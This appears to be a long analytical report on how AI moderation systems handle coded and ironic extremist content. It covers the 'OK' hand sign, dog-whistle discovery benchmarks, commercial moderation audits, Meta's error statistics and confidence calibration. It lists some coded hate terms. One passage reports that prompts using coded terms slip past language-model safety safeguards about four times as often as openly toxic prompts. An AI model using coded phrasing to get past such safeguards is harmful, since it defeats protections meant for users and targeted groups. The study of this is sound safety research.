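
Many codes go through the same cycle. A phrase gains a hidden meaning, outsiders learn it, and moderation systems start to flag it. Insiders then move on, and the systems flag ordinary users of the old phrase. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, call coded language a moving target because people can replace a code word once others recognise it.

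### The "OK" hand sign

The "OK" hand sign went through most of this cycle, though in an unusual order. In February 2017 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan proposed flooding social media with the false claim that the gesture meant "white power", hoping that people on the left would overreact. The hoax faded after a few days, but it spread widely when users revived it in late April. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish civil rights organisation, traced these events in *How the “OK” Symbol Became a Popular Trolling Gesture* (2017). When the ADL updated the article in September 2018, it still thought that most people on the right who posed with the sign wanted to provoke the left. Some white supremacists also used it, generally as a joke among themselves.

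The "OK" hand sign began as a hoax, but some white supremacists came to use it sincerely. The Christchurch gunman made the sign in court in March 2019, and that September the ADL added it and 35 other symbols to its database of hate symbols. *Anti-Defamation League says 'OK' hand signal is a racist symbol* (Willis, 2019) reported the listing on 26 September. In WHYY's *The ‘OK’ hand gesture is now listed as a symbol of hate*, the ADL's Oren Segal explained that actual white supremacists had adopted the hoax, but that most people still just meant "OK". The investigative group Bellingcat also describes the sign as an unironic far-right symbol, but one that people should always judge in context.

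Less than three months after the listing, on 14 December 2019, students from two American military academies made a similar gesture on live television at the Army–Navy football game, and reports suggested that it was racist. The Naval Academy's investigators reviewed the footage, held more than two dozen interviews and obtained background checks from the FBI. They concluded that the students had been playing the "circle game", in which people trick each other into looking at the gesture (U.S. Naval Academy, *USNA Completes Investigation Into Hand Gestures*, 2019). West Point reached the same conclusion about its cadets (*Results of Investigation into Hand Gestures*, 2019). The investigations took six days, while a moderation system has to judge a photo of the same gesture almost at once.

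The sign has since gained another meaning in the True Crime Community, the subculture linked to the Jakarta school bombing. According to ADL's *Okay Hand Gesture*, the bomber posted a photo of himself making the sign before the attack in November 2025, and a school shooter in Madison, Wisconsin, had done the same in 2024. Most members use it to show that they know about famous killers, without violent intent and often without any white supremacist meaning. Most people outside the community still use it to mean "OK", and the ADL warns that many of them have been falsely accused of racism.

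White supremacists had little reason to abandon the OK sign once outsiders knew about it, because no platform could ban such a common gesture. Outsiders also came to believe the sign had a hidden meaning before it did. A system updated from social media in the spring of 2017 could therefore have learned the hoax as fact. Even if it had learned that the claim was a hoax, it would have been out of date by 2019, because white supremacists had by then adopted the sign in earnest.

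A platform's own list of symbols can go out of date too. Meta told the Oversight Board that it sorts the symbols of banned organisations and ideologies into three lists. The first is very short and contains notorious symbols. The second is much longer and contains symbols used mostly in connection with a banned group or ideology. In routine moderation, Meta treats symbols on either list as violations. The third, also very short, contains symbols with common innocent uses, such as the Odal rune, and specialists judge these in context. By June 2025 Meta was continuously updating the long list but had not completed a systematic audit of either short one.

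The Oversight Board recommended regular audits and a system to detect sudden surges in wrongful removals. In its August 2025 reply, Meta accepted that the use of symbols changes and agreed to look into a process for taking symbols off the lists. It also said it already had a system for detecting when its banks of banned images start to match permitted posts. That system would be less useful for a gesture, which looks different in every photo.

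### Finding a code that nobody has listed

GPT-4 did fairly well at recognising listed codes in the tests by Kruk and colleagues, a task that requires choosing between known meanings of a known phrase. A system has to find the phrase first if the code is new. Suppose people on a platform use 50,000 common words and phrases, and 20 of them have recently become codes. If a system finds 16 of the 20 but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will produce about 500 false positives, and only about 3% of the phrases it flags will be codes. A new code is also rare at first, and the phrase may be innocent in many of the posts that contain it.

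Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2025), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, built a test of discovery called FETCH. A system receives a collection of posts and a random fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and has to find the other four-fifths. The researchers used three collections:

- **Reddit:** 16,000 posts from the collection by Kruk and colleagues, each containing a dog whistle that GPT-4 had identified.
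- **Gab:** about 300,000 posts from a far-right alternative to Twitter, where dog whistles are more common than on most networks.
- **Twitter:** 7 million tweets from 2017 to 2022, of which 1 million contained a possible dog whistle.

The tested methods came from existing research on euphemisms. Some look for words that appear in similar contexts to known coded terms. Others use a small language model to predict which words or phrases could replace a known term in a sentence.

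The researchers' own method, EarShot, compares whole posts. It converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts with similar meanings have similar numbers. For each post that contains a known dog whistle, it retrieves the most similar other post. In one version, a language model lists any dog whistles it finds in the retrieved posts. In the other, a model first discards posts that seem harmless, and a separate program extracts the most important words from the rest.

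Sasse and colleagues scored the methods with F0.5, a relative of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall, because people have to check every wrong suggestion. These are the best results on each collection:

| | Existing methods (F0.5) | EarShot (F0.5) | EarShot's precision | EarShot's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5.9% | 23.3% | 20.3% | 56.3% |
| Gab | 1.9% | 5.7% | 14.8% | under 2% |
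| Twitter | 2.5% | 4.6% | 10.0% | under 2% |

Sasse and colleagues say the existing methods scored below 5%, although the best one reached 5.9% on Reddit. They report that EarShot improved on these methods by 2 to 20 points. EarShot's best score was higher than the best existing method's by about 2 points on Twitter, 4 on Gab and 17 on Reddit, where the task was easiest because every post contained a dog whistle.

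On Twitter, the most realistic collection, the best version of EarShot found almost none of the hidden dog whistles. Another version, in which Llama 3.1 8B listed the dog whistles directly, found 60% of them, but a moderator would have had to check more than 100 suggestions for each correct one.

The precision figures are somewhat too low, because a real dog whistle counts as a mistake if it isn't on the researchers' list. The researchers found several unlisted terms among the suggestions from Reddit and Gab that they considered genuine codes. Some are convincing, but others, such as "oligarchy" and "brainwashing", are words that antisemites sometimes use as codes and most other people use literally. A platform that flagged those words would catch many ordinary users.

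In other ways the test was too easy. The researchers withheld the terms from the system, but its language models could already have seen them during training. They also labelled the Gab and Twitter posts by matching words, so any mention of "bankers" counted as a possible dog whistle. Their list includes the milk emoji, although in 2017 the ADL had described the supposed link between milk and white supremacy as another 4chan hoax.

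EarShot still missed emoji, many of the newer terms, and phrases with many ordinary uses, such as "Federal Reserve". It tended to return older, better-known dog whistles, which a platform would probably have listed already. The language models in the test had at most 13 billion parameters, and today's best models would very likely do better. They would still have a problem with false leads, because new codes are rare.

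Coded terms can also get past the safeguards on what models write. *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts with coded terms produced harmful output about four times as often as the same prompts with openly toxic terms. This result doesn't measure how well models moderate other people's posts.

### How fresh context helps

Once someone suspects a term is coded, a language model can often work out its meaning from a few examples. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynistic Incels. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to define terms from each forum, and sociologists who specialise in these groups checked the definitions.

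The model correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms when the prompt gave only the term and a general explanation of in-group language. This rose to 90.3% when the prompt included detailed instructions, the forum's name and ten posts containing the term. On Stormfront the model reached only 73.5%, perhaps because users there rely more on acronyms and symbols, which are hard to work out from the surrounding words.

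The example posts helped much less when the model had to decide whether a word belonged to the group's language. With them, it recognised more of the real terms but also wrongly accepted more ordinary words. Examples can also mislead a model in the first task. One term was both a transphobic meme and the name of a helicopter, and all ten example posts happened to be about helicopters.

The results are still good evidence for Meta's claim that its systems can follow changing code words. A platform can add ten posts to a prompt in an afternoon, while thousands of reviewers would need new instructions and time to learn them. De Kock and colleagues didn't measure how quickly people learn the same terms, but a large workforce is unlikely to learn them as fast.

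A model can also look up unfamiliar terms. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) proposes using language models with search access to judge new Chinese expressions, partly because platforms can't afford to retrain their systems often. Search works best after somebody has published a correct explanation. In May 2017, a search for the "OK" sign could have returned the hoaxers' posts as well as the ADL's article about the hoax.

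Platforms that can retrain their detectors may benefit from artificial examples. *PersonaHate* (2026) tested detectors on six topics of hatred that emerged after researchers collected the older datasets. A detector updated with artificial posts beat every commercial moderation service tested on four of the topics, leading by 31.4 points on hatred related to face masks. A company can fall behind simply by not updating its system. Some of the services missed many hateful posts about the six topics, which included the Capitol riot and the war in Ukraine, even though the topics were already several years old.

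Newer models detect coded language fairly well in recent posts. Firoozfar and colleagues collected 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts written between October 2025 and May 2026, and tested whether models could tell which contained coded language of any kind. When the prompt described the main ways people build codes, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 were right about 83% to 84% of the time. Two classifiers that relied on patterns of words and letters were right about 68% of the time on terms absent from their training data. On 800 Chinese reviews, however, accuracy with the same prompt ranged from 63% for DeepSeek to 81% for Claude.

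These posts were new, but many of their codes probably weren't, because the researchers found part of the sample by searching for terms from earlier studies. Most of the codes also had nothing to do with extremism. People use coded language to discuss sex, drugs or their own mental health on platforms that restrict those subjects, so a post can be coded and harmless. Firoozfar and colleagues think the method could help with initial screening but "cannot justify automatic enforcement".

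### Why detection starts late

All of these updates depend on somebody noticing that the language has changed. Suppose a group uses a code for twelve weeks and outsiders take eight weeks to notice it. A platform that then needs three weeks to retrain its classifier will catch the code only in the last week. A platform that can edit a prompt the same day will catch it for the last four weeks, but still misses the first eight. Human reviewers would miss those eight weeks too, unless some of them followed the group closely, so the delay is no reason to prefer people to models.

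A model may also misread a code that was in its training data if the older meaning appeared there much more often. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) give the example of "gammon", a kind of ham that became a British political insult. They tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022, even though its training data continued into 2023. They suggest that models rely too much on older associations.

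Much of that fall may have occurred because hateful posts were rarer in the 2022 sample. One of the other models seems to have labelled every post harmless, which, given its scores, would mean that hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample but only about 29% of the 2022 one. F1 falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if a model is just as good at recognising them. A model that caught 81% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 31% of harmless ones in both years would have dropped from 0.76 to about 0.63. That would leave only a small decline to attribute to changing language.

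A second experiment avoids this problem. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one contained an established expression and the other a new expression with the same meaning, so both should have received the same verdict. Six of the 20 models gave different verdicts in more than 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. The new expressions were general ones, such as "doomscrolling", and unfamiliar extremist code could easily change verdicts more often.

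A high score on an ordinary test did not predict a good result on either experiment. The researchers ranked the models on four established datasets, including *Latent Hatred* and HateXplain, and compared those rankings with the ones from the two experiments. Most of the correlations were slightly negative, and all were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A platform that chose its model from the published rankings might therefore miss the one that best handles changing language.

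### What a fair test needs

A fair test would use posts written after the model's training data ended. Because new posts can contain old codes, researchers would also need to record when each code first appeared. If the model can search the web, they would have to limit it to pages that existed when the post was published. Otherwise it could find a later article explaining the code, which a platform could not have done at the time.

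People who know the community should label the posts, as in the study by de Kock and colleagues, but preferably with several experts for each term instead of one. They should also date their judgements. In 2017 an expert could reasonably have labelled a photo of the "OK" sign as trolling, and two years later might have labelled a similar one as sincere. Evaluations shouldn't penalise a model for failing to predict that change.

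The test also needs ordinary uses of the same phrases, with each use roughly as common as it is in real posts. For the "OK" sign, that would mean many photos of people who just meant "OK", some of people playing the circle game or trolling, and a few of white supremacists. Researchers could add invented codes from hoaxes that never caught on, to check whether a system wrongly treats them as real. They should report recall and the false positive rate separately for each period, since F1 can change just because hateful posts become rarer.

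Repeating the test every week after a code appears would show how long a system takes to catch it, and how long it keeps flagging the code after insiders drop it. Giving trained reviewers the same posts and background would test whether models learn new codes faster than people. None of the studies above meets all of these conditions. FETCH used terms that were already known, de Kock and colleagues didn't account for time, and the posts in *Hatevolution* were older than GPT-4o's training data. Firoozfar and colleagues had recent posts, but their annotators judged coded language in general, not the language of a community they knew well.

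## What wrong removals and missed posts cost

How often a system's flags are right depends partly on how rare violations are. On a hypothetical platform, people publish 10 million posts a day, and one in 1,000 breaks the rules on extremist content. An AI system with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would correctly flag 9,000 of the 10,000 violating posts and wrongly flag 99,900 of the 9,990,000 permitted ones. Only about 8% of its 108,900 flags would be right.

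Researchers could easily miss this problem, because many test sets are balanced, with as many violating posts as permitted ones. Given 1,000 of each, the same system would flag 900 violating posts and 10 permitted ones, a precision of 99%. If $\pi$ is the share of posts that break the rules, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

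When $\pi$ is tiny, even a small $F$ produces more wrong flags than correct ones. If engineers could cut the false positive rate to 0.1% without losing recall, precision on the hypothetical platform would rise to about 47%, so slightly more than half of the flags would still be wrong.

### Moving the threshold

The platform could also reduce its false positives overnight by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more violating posts. Suppose the higher threshold lowers recall to 60%:

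| Hypothetical system | Violating posts missed | Permitted posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 1,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| Better model, same recall | 1,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| Original model, higher threshold | 4,000 | 9,990 | 38% |

For the original model, the higher threshold prevents about 30 wrong removals for each additional violating post it misses. Many people would accept that trade-off if the missed posts were tasteless jokes, but not if they were threats. The change affects posts with middling scores, which probably include many ambiguous jokes. It makes no difference to coded posts that the model doesn't recognise and scores near zero.

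In 2025, Meta set out to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. By August, it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that total removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, fell by as much as 50%, while the amount of violating content stayed about the same in most areas.

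On those figures, Meta gained a lot and lost little. But a company can make fewer wrong removals just by removing fewer posts. If it removes 100 posts, 15 of them wrongly, and later removes 50 with the same precision, it halves its wrong removals without getting better at judging posts. It also leaves up about 42 violating posts that it would previously have removed. Meta's estimates of how much violating content remains should show such an increase, unless the people or systems making those estimates also miss coded posts.

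### Two audits that found both errors

Some systems remove too much and too little at once. Streamers on the live-streaming site Twitch can turn on AutoMod, a tool that uses machine learning to hold back unwanted viewer comments in the chat. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) had bots post more than 107,000 comments from four hate speech collections on streams that only the researchers could see. They ran the tests in December 2024 and January 2025, with every filter for discrimination and slurs at its strictest setting.

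AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments and wrongly blocked 16% of the harmless ones. Of the comments it blocked, 56% were hateful, which is only a little better than blocking at random, since nearly half of all the comments were hateful. The rates varied a lot between collections. In the collection written to fool classifiers, AutoMod caught 41% of the hateful comments but also blocked 41% of the harmless ones. Among the real tweets in *Latent Hatred*, it blocked 3% of the harmless ones but caught only 6% of the hateful ones.

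The researchers then took 110 offensive comments that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the names of groups with slurs. AutoMod caught all of them. The researchers also had GPT-4o put 20 sensitive phrases into educational or empowering sentences, because Twitch's guidelines allow people to use sensitive words in an empowering way "when such intent is clear". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

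AutoMod makes both errors because it reacts to particular words. A streamer can't fix that by changing the setting, because a stricter filter blocks more of the educational sentences and still misses politely worded hatred. A better model might fix it, since language models that received Twitch's guidelines in a prompt did much better on the same kind of material. The audit is therefore evidence about a tool that Twitch was using in early 2025, not about the limits of AI.

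Websites that don't build their own systems can buy access to one. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent over five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. These are the error rates on two of their four collections, one of mostly explicit hate in long comments and one of implicit hate and stereotypes in real posts:

| Service | Explicit: harmless flagged | Explicit: hateful missed | Implicit: harmless flagged | Implicit: hateful missed |
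|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| Perspective API | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Every service missed more of the implicit hate than the explicit hate. Google's service caught nearly all the explicit hate, but only by flagging more than half of the harmless comments too. In another dataset, it flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful.

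Some of these errors come from the choice of threshold rather than the model's ability to distinguish hateful text from harmless text. On ToxiGen, a collection of largely machine-written implicit hate, Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless sentences but missed 75% of the hateful ones. Its AUROC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful sentences. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give customers better advice on choosing thresholds.

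Two of the researchers also read a sample of about 2,000 errors. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the missed posts, depending on the service. Counter-speech, in which people argue against hatred and often repeat it to do so, made up 6% to 9% of the wrong flags, and slurs reclaimed by the groups they target made up as much as 10%. The researchers disagreed with some of the original labels. They thought that 2% to 13% of the supposed wrong flags were hateful and that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses were not hateful.

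The collections all had equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, so a customer, whose posts would mostly be harmless, would see far lower precision. If one post in 1,000 were hateful, only one in 80 flags would be correct even from Amazon's service performing as it did on explicit hate. The true figure would probably be better, because most ordinary posts are easier to recognise as harmless than the ones researchers choose for tests.

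### Jokes, news and evidence that platforms remove

People who oppose extremists often have to repeat their words or show their symbols, and Meta's rules expect them to make their purpose clear. In its 2025 decision on symbols, the Oversight Board revealed that moderators use a wider definition of a "reference" than the public one. The public policy mentions "unclear humor", but the internal definition also covers unclear satire and incidental depictions. A satirist could therefore read the public rules carefully and still not know what moderators look for.

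Posting an extremist symbol without a caption is also risky. Meta usually allows the Odal rune, but it removes images of the rune that have no caption or context. These removals don't bring a strike, the penalty that counts against an account. For the most notorious symbols, a captionless image that focuses on the symbol is removed and also brings a strike. A cartoonist whose parody works without words therefore faces a greater risk of removal or a strike than one who explains the joke.

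Removing an innocent but unclear joke wouldn't count as an error in Meta's statistics, because it is correct enforcement if the rule tells moderators to remove unclear humour. Precision measures whether moderators followed the rule, so a platform could have perfect precision and still remove a lot of satire.

The Board members who wanted to keep the "Slavic Army" post made a similar complaint. They thought its removal showed how the rule on unclear references could lead to over-enforcement, and they urged Meta to check whether the rule needed narrowing. The post dated from 2016 and had fewer than 100 views. The whole Board was concerned about this kind of over-enforcement but couldn't say how common it was, because Meta doesn't collect detailed enough data on symbols.

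Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Posts That Include From the River to the Sea* (2024) summarises the Board's decision on Facebook posts about Palestine that used this ambiguous phrase. Users who reported the posts argued that the phrase broke Meta's rules on hate speech, incitement and dangerous organisations. Meta had left the posts up, and the Board upheld its decisions. A system that treated the phrase itself as a violation would have removed them all.

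News reports can look like propaganda because they name the same groups. Clio and the Contemporary's *From Counterterrorism to Content Moderation* (2026) describes how Meta removed a post by the Palestinian radio station Raya FM reporting that Hamas's military wing had claimed responsibility for firing rockets at four Israeli towns. The example comes from 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights group that documented at least 3,520 restrictions on Palestinian-related content between 2021 and 2025. That count isn't an error rate, because it excludes similar posts that Meta left alone and may include restrictions that were justified.

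Evidence of atrocities has the same problem. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Meta removed a video of hostages being kidnapped from Israel. It restored the video behind a warning screen once the Oversight Board took up the case, but kept it out of recommendations. The Board objected to the limit on recommendations too, because fewer people would see a post meant to draw attention to human rights abuses.

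Restoring a post can't fully undo a wrong removal. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, on 17 October 2026, at the height of a national day of action. The account was back in about 90 minutes, but its administrators couldn't use it for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said the next day that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Neither explanation involves misreading a joke, so the case is evidence of the harm automated mistakes can do, but not of how well AI understands irony.

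Penalties can make a single misreading much worse. The Oversight Board warned in 2024 that automated systems act so fast that strikes can pile up and disable an account before anyone checks them. Hartmann and colleagues also cite research in which people whose posts about disability were wrongly removed began to censor themselves or use the platform less. Error counts don't include the posts that people decide not to write.

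### Extremist material that stays online

Missed posts are harder to count because someone first has to find them, but researchers have done so repeatedly. In March 2023, four years after the Christchurch attack, Smith, O’Connor and Keneally needed only a few hours to find material about it on TikTok, as they report in *It is (still) shockingly easy to find terrorist content on TikTok* (2023). The Forward's *Here’s one big reason why online antisemitism and extremism are so hard* describes an earlier ISD study in which TikTok blocked searches for "Hitler" but not for "H1tler". Users had also turned a popular meme of a confused John Travolta into Holocaust denial, and their version drew tens of thousands of views.

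Those examples are old, and a current model would have no difficulty with "H1tler", but jokes and codes are still common. A September 2026 post on the VOX-Pol blog described antisemitism on TikTok as taking the form of a number, an emoji or a joke about a hollow earth.

Some posts also stay up after people report them. INACH's *ME 2026*, a monitoring exercise by a network of organisations that work against online hate, covered more than 2,000 reported cases in 2025. TikTok and Facebook removed a relatively high share of the posts users reported, while YouTube and Instagram removed a much smaller share. Facebook and Instagram belong to the same company, so the quality of Meta's models alone can't easily explain the difference between them. The exercise can't measure how often platforms miss coded posts, because it includes only posts that somebody recognised as hateful.

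ISD's *Beyond Extremism* (GNET, February 2026) covers communities that celebrate violence without any political or religious goal. ISD links one of them, the True Crime Community, to at least 15 school shootings or disputed plots since January 2024. Another, the 764 network, blackmails children into harming themselves. Police in 28 countries arrested more than 200 people linked to 764 between 2020 and 2025.

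These communities use swastikas and other extremist symbols mainly to look evil. Fans of Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a Black church in 2015, discuss his haircut more often than his neo-Nazi beliefs. Many members of the True Crime Community label their profiles "Does Not Condone", but ISD argues that they still help drive its discussions. A keyword filter would struggle with this material, and a system that looked for extremist ideology might correctly find none and leave up a post that glorifies a murderer. *Between Meme Culture and Warning Behaviour* (Landress, 2026) describes the same difficulty for moderators and school safety staff, who see violent-looking memes that don't recruit for a group or declare any intention.

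ISD thinks platforms' existing rules already cover many of these harms, so they may not need new ones. It blames fragmented enforcement that reacts to individual posts or accounts, which lets banned users regroup quickly. If that is right, a model that is better at classifying memes would solve only part of the problem. Platforms would also have to link related accounts and recognise people who return under new names.

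The report doesn't measure how many posts platforms missed, and the link to attacks doesn't show that removing particular memes would have prevented any of them, so the harm from a missed post is very uncertain. Most hateful jokes probably lead to no violence, but they can still drive away the people they target, and a few may do great harm.

### Which error rates platforms publish

Meta publishes more about its mistakes than most platforms do, but not the figures needed to judge how it handles extremist irony. Social Media Today reports that Meta released its global precision for the first time for the third quarter of 2025, and that it was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram.

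People estimate precision by labeling a sample of removed posts as violating or not. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company may have two people label a post and a third break ties. This catches careless mistakes, but it hides real disagreement about a joke.

The global figure also reflects spam more than anything else. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, compared with fewer than 10 million that break its rules on violence and incitement. In early 2025 it removed 3.4 million hateful posts in a quarter from Facebook and Instagram together, according to EMARKETER. Suppose Meta removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and those 3.4 million hateful posts with 50% precision. Overall precision would be

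$$\frac{0.92 \times 300 + 0.5 \times 3.4}{303.4} \approx 91.5\%.$$

Half of the hateful posts could be mistakes, and the overall figure would hardly change. Meta measures precision separately for different harms, because it needs those figures to estimate its total number of wrong removals. But its public data on hateful conduct cover other things:

| What Meta publishes on hateful conduct | What it leaves open |
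|---|---|
| Prevalence, an estimate of how much violating content people see | What share of all violating posts Meta caught |
| Amount of content it acted on | How much of that content broke the rules |
| Share it found before users reported it | How much nobody found |
| Appeals and restored posts | Wrong removals that nobody appealed or that Meta failed to correct |

Prevalence comes closest to measuring missed posts, but it doesn't measure recall. None of the figures separates jokes from other posts. An October 2026 report by ISD, which Wallace quotes, found that platforms in general had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them.

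### Comparing AI with human reviewers

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's move to AI moderation had been "a mess". As Dupré reports, they said the systems had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts they should have kept. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size. Employees also said mistakes had become harder to correct, even for users who knew someone at the company.

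Meta rejected the criticism, repeating that its systems make fewer mistakes than humans on average and find more violations. It said people can appeal and called claims that it enforces its rules based on political affiliation "baseless".

The employees gave no error rates, and they have reason to be unhappy with the new system after seeing colleagues lose their jobs. But their account and Meta's could both be true if moderation has improved on ordinary posts while fewer people remain to correct mistakes on nuanced ones.

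Machine translation can cause this kind of trouble. During Brazil's 2026 election, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's automatic translation had turned a jibe at his opponent, "Flávio, future prisoner", into "Flávio future president". The Portuguese word for prisoner, *presidiário*, looks a lot like the word for president. The complaint was about what readers saw, not moderation, but a moderator or model relying on that translation would have mistaken an insult for praise.

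Human reviewers also make many mistakes. One mistakenly added the cartoon about Colombian police to Meta's bank of banned images, and Meta's first review left up posts that used monkey emojis for Black people. Companies often outsource the work to people who see disturbing material for low pay, sometimes as little as $1.80 an hour. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies that found racial and other biases in human moderation. Tired reviewers with a few seconds for each post are unlikely to judge content as well as the specialists whose labels researchers use.

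Meta hasn't published an error rate for its reviewers alone, so it's hard to say how often they err. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes than reviewers could have an error rate of 8.7% if theirs is 10%, or 26% if theirs is 30%.

Human reviewers and AI models can fail differently even when their error rates are equal. Suppose 1,000 people share the same parody of a neo-Nazi meme, and each human reviewer has a 20% chance of misreading it. The reviewers would remove about 200 copies. A model that misreads the parody may remove all 1,000, while one that understands it may remove none. The model's mistake is easier to correct, since one change can restore every copy, but all the copies stay down until somebody notices. A single fault can also affect the whole platform. Meta reports that a bug briefly more than doubled its wrong removals at the end of 2025.

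### How law and values affect the balance

The law affects which moderation mistakes are risky for a platform. Shukla and colleagues note that platforms in richer countries are often protected from liability for what users post, and that few laws tell them what to allow, with exceptions in places such as Germany. A platform with that protection faces little legal risk if it misses a hateful joke. The legal risk is different for terrorist content, because the United States expanded its lists of designated terrorists and its sanctions on people who support them after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Clio and the Contemporary argues that this approach shaped Meta's rules on dangerous organisations, and that those rules now restrict legitimate political speech.

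Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state that restricts speech must show that the restriction follows a clear rule, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. The covenant binds states, but the Oversight Board applies the same test to Meta, which has committed to respecting human rights. The UN committee that interprets the covenant says states should generally allow flags and symbols, even ones that recall a painful past, unless people directly and predominantly associate them with incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

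The test still leaves room for disagreement. In the "Slavic Army" case, most of the Board thought that the post could encourage violence and that removing it was proportionate. The minority saw no direct risk of imminent harm and suggested that Meta could have shown the post to fewer people instead.

Courts may also care about who is affected by the errors. In October 2026, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the two presidential candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta blamed technical faults and denied favouring either side, but prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates. A platform with a low overall error rate could therefore still face legal trouble if most of its errors hurt one side.

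Where the law leaves a choice, the best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let $a$ be the harm of removing a permitted post and $b$ the harm of leaving up a violating one. If a post has a probability $p$ of breaking the rules, removing it causes an expected harm of $(1-p)a$, and leaving it up causes $pb$. Removal is then the less harmful choice when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Someone who thinks both mistakes are equally bad should remove posts that are more likely than not to break the rules. If a missed post is nine times as bad as a wrong removal, the threshold for removal falls from 50% to 10%, and if a wrong removal is four times as bad as a missed post, it rises to 80%. Two people could agree that a "rocket scientists" meme has a 30% chance of breaking the rules and still disagree about removing it because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

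Groups that watch platforms weigh these harms differently. In *Policy Advisory Opinion 2025-02-13 Regarding New Cases Involving Symbols*, written for CyberWell, Cohen Montemayor (2025) writes that people have used the inverted red triangle, an ordinary-looking symbol, to incite violence against Jews and Israelis, and asks Meta to address such misuse. EFF worries more about wrongful removals. Neither position follows from an error rate, so a more accurate model would reduce the number of disputed posts but wouldn't settle the disagreement.

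Platforms can also demote a post, showing it to fewer people, instead of removing it. Suppose demotion does a fifth of the harm of a wrong removal when the post is allowed, and prevents half the harm when the post violates the rules. If a wrong removal and a missed violation are equally bad, demotion is better than doing nothing once the probability of a violation passes $0.2/(0.2+0.5)$, or about 29%, compared with 50% for removal. But people may never find out that their posts were demoted, and the Oversight Board has criticised Meta for demoting posts without explaining why.

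## Whether a system can tell which posts need a human reviewer

Supporters of all three answers could accept a system that decides the clear posts and refers the unclear ones to human reviewers. But the system has to recognise an unclear post before any reviewer has read it.

A post can be unclear because the system is likely to misjudge it or because people disagree about it. The German "rocket scientists" joke is easy to judge for anyone who knows the code and the account, but hard for a model without that information. Oversight Board members understood the "Slavic Army" post but disagreed about it. A signal used to flag posts for human review may therefore catch one kind and miss the other.

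### What a confidence score can do

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own confidence. A platform can use the probability the model assigns to its answer, or prompt the model for a percentage. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches how often the model is right. A well-calibrated model correctly classifies about 900 of every 1,000 posts that it judges with 90% confidence.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six open general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven public safety collections. All six were overconfident. A simple correction called temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each probability $p$ by a number $T$, which engineers choose using posts with known labels:

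$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $T = 3$, a confidence of 99% becomes 82%, and 95% becomes 73%. The correction cut the models' calibration error to between about a sixth and a third of its original size. But it doesn't change how the posts rank by confidence, so a platform that sends its least confident decisions to human reviewers would send the same ones as before.

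To refer the right posts to human reviewers, a system most needs to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma 2 9B, but only from about 32% to 24.7% for OLMo 2 7B. OLMo was still one of the best calibrated of the six models, because its average confidence was closer to its true accuracy, but its confidence was a poor indicator of which answers were wrong. These are small, older models, and few platforms could have people review half of their posts.

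Disputed posts are also a problem because calibration normally assumes that each item has one right label, as *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) instead compared a model's probabilities with how annotators split over the severity of bullying comments on Instagram. All five annotators chose the same level for only 4.1% of the comments studied. Temperature scaling closed about half of the gap between the model's probabilities and the best achievable match, and 63% of the gap on the English irony corpus.

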